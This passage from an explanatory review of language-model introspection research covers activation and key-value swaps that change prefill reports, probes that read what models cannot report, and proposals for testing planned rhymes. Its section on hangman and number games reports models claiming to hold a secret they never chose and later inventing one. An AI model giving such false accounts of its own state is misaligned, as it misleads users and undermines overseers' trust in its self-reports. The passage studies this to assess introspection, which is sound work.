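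Here, an earlier state affects what a model reports about its own words, whereas in the rhyme experiments it affects which words the model writes later. The model therefore uses the state as information about itself as well as about the text. Lindsey suggests that some attention heads compare the word in the reply with the prediction the model stored beforehand.

However, the stored prediction in this test is only for the next word, not for a later word that the model has to lead up to. The injection could also have changed what the sentence seemed to be about. If Opus represented the sentence as related to bread, "bread" would be a plausible response even if the model reconsidered the question from scratch. Lindsey checked that Opus could still copy the sentence accurately in the same setup, but a model can copy a sentence and still misrepresent what it is about.

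Lindsey took the vector from the model's state just before the model answered "Tell me about bread", so the vector could represent bread, the intention to write about bread, or both.

### Checking an answer against an earlier topic

G. and Lindsey ran a similar test on Llama-3.1-70B, the model that seemed to choose a food before it began its answer. They gave it an open-ended request, such as to think of a food, and then asked whether someone had prefilled the start of its response. When they prefilled the response with "Haggis is", the model correctly reported the prefill.

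The researchers then replaced the keys and values stored at the token positions of the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis. This made the model less likely to report a prefill, even when they made the change after the response was complete, so that it could affect only the report. In five subject areas where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the probability the model gave to "prefilled" fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth.

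In the reverse experiment, the model had freely chosen its own topic, and inserting the keys and values from the haggis request could make it report a prefill that had never happened. The researchers produced such false reports in all eight areas they tested, though not from every starting point they tried for the replacement.

The report didn't depend on the model's representation of surprise, although that representation helps explain why models are more confident when reading their own text. When G. and Lindsey applied only the part of the change that concerned surprise, the report stayed the same. Applying the rest of the change reproduced the full effect.

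This is good evidence that the report depends on the model's internal states at the tokens of the user's request. It is weaker evidence that the model checks a topic it chose for itself, because the replacement request asks for haggis. An outsider who read that request would also judge "Haggis is" an obvious way to begin and an answer about pizza wrong.

A better test would swap the model's states between two open requests that name no food but lead it to choose different foods. If the swap changed the model's report, the wording of the requests could not easily explain the change.

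Models can also recognise prefills from clues in the text. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted passages that contradicted preferences a model normally expressed, such as its choice between indie and blockbuster games. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9 to 35 percent of the insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never disowned its own text. With the most effective prompting, it recognised 95 percent of the insertions placed in its reasoning. But recognition depended mainly on whether the style was unusual, which another reader could also notice. Opus often returned to its normal preference without reporting that anything was wrong.

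### Information that doesn't reach the answer

A model may hold information that it can't report. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with OLMo 3 32B. The researchers gave the model nine numbered sentences, altered its hidden states at one of them, and asked it which one. They also trained a linear probe on the same trials to identify that sentence from the model's state just before its answer.

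Early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3 percent of the time, while the model's answers were at chance, or 11.1 percent. In the released base model, the probe reached 99.1 percent and the model reached 89.6 percent. A model can therefore contain information that a probe can easily read long before the model can use it in a report. Similarly, a probe that finds a rhyme at a line break is no evidence that the model could name the rhyme.

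The released model's accuracy also depended on which layer the researchers altered, and fell to 37.7 percent when they altered layer 6 instead of layer 0. So a model that fails to report one state may still be able to report others.

*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) describes a more natural example, in which models predict whether they will come up with a word. Before the models tried, probes on their hidden states predicted failure better than chance, but the models' own verbal ratings did not reliably. The average failure rate of five other models predicted failure better than the probes did, so much of what the probes detected may have been how hard the word was for models in general.

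Some reports may also understate what a model can detect. In Lindsey's main experiment, Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named an injected concept in about 20 percent of trials, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. *Latent Introspection* (2026) replicates the detection result in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, where the detection signal appeared in the middle layers and weakened before the output. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, removing the directions associated with refusing requests improves detection by about 50 percent.

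But models can detect an injection more easily than they can name its content. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) replicated the detection result in large open models and found that they often detected something unusual but named the wrong concept, tending towards common, concrete ones. If a model could detect only that a planned word was present, its report would reveal little about what it was about to say.

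*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which the prompt alone pushed a model toward a concept. In these trials, four open models often wrongly reported that their hidden states had been altered, which suggests that they were detecting unusual activity in general. If so, this ability may not help a model report a planned rhyme, because such a rhyme normally fits its context and would not register as unusual.

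### Reporting a plan that may not exist

A model can also report a plan it does not have. In an example from *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), GPT-5.1 hosts the word-guessing game and tells the user it is thinking of a secret five-letter word. It rejects a guess of "A", but when the user asks it to be honest, it replies that it never chose a word and was only playing the role of a host.

*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026) reports similar behaviour in a number-guessing game. ChatGPT claimed to have a secret number in all five games. When the experimenter asked for it, ChatGPT made one up four times and once said it had forgotten. Five games is a small sample, but the behaviour is easy to explain as imitation, because people who host such games do have a secret in mind and say so.

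GPT-5.1's later denial isn't reliable evidence either. The denial included the claim that the model has no hidden place to store a word, but later positions in a transformer can use hidden states from earlier ones, and Haiku stored "rabbit" in such a state. GPT-5.1 might have represented a likely word without committing to it. Finding out would require examining its internal states, since neither its earlier claim nor its denial can settle the question.

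Even a correct report may not be caused by the plan it describes. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, argue that one model's account of how it did some creative writing is not introspection. If Haiku said that it chose "rabbit" before writing the line, that would be true. But poets often describe their work that way, so Haiku could be repeating a familiar explanation, as it did with addition. Lindsey therefore requires that a report change when the state it describes changes, and that the model not infer the state from its own earlier output.

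Singh and colleagues show how easily a model can appear to have access to its own hidden states when it could be relying on the input text alone. In earlier experiments, models had learned to predict labels that researchers computed from the models' hidden states. Simple classifiers that used only the initial vectors of the input words predicted these labels as well or better. When Singh and colleagues made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models did little better than always choosing the more common label.

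### Asking a model to name its rhyme

No published study seems to have asked a model to name its planned rhyme and compared the answer with its internal states. Gemma3 27B would be a good model to test, since its rhyme usually depends on its internal state at the line break. Researchers could give it a first line and a line break, then ask which word will end the next line. Because the question comes after the line break, it would not change the state there, and the model could still use that state to answer. In a separate run, the model would write the second line without being asked the question.

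As a control, a second model should predict Gemma's ending from the same first line. But even if Gemma did better, it might be recomputing its most likely rhyme when it processes the question, rather than reporting an earlier plan.

To rule this out, the researchers could take the line ending in "fright" and, without changing its text, replace the state at its line break with the one from the line ending in "fear". A model that reasons from the text would still name a word such as "night", while one that uses the stored state should name a word that rhymes with "fear".

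The altered state might make the model output a word like "near" whatever the question. Researchers should therefore ask an unrelated question as a control, and a yes-or-no question about the ending, such as whether it will rhyme with "night". If the altered state makes the model end its line with "near", but the model still predicts "night" when asked, then it has a plan that it can't report under those conditions.
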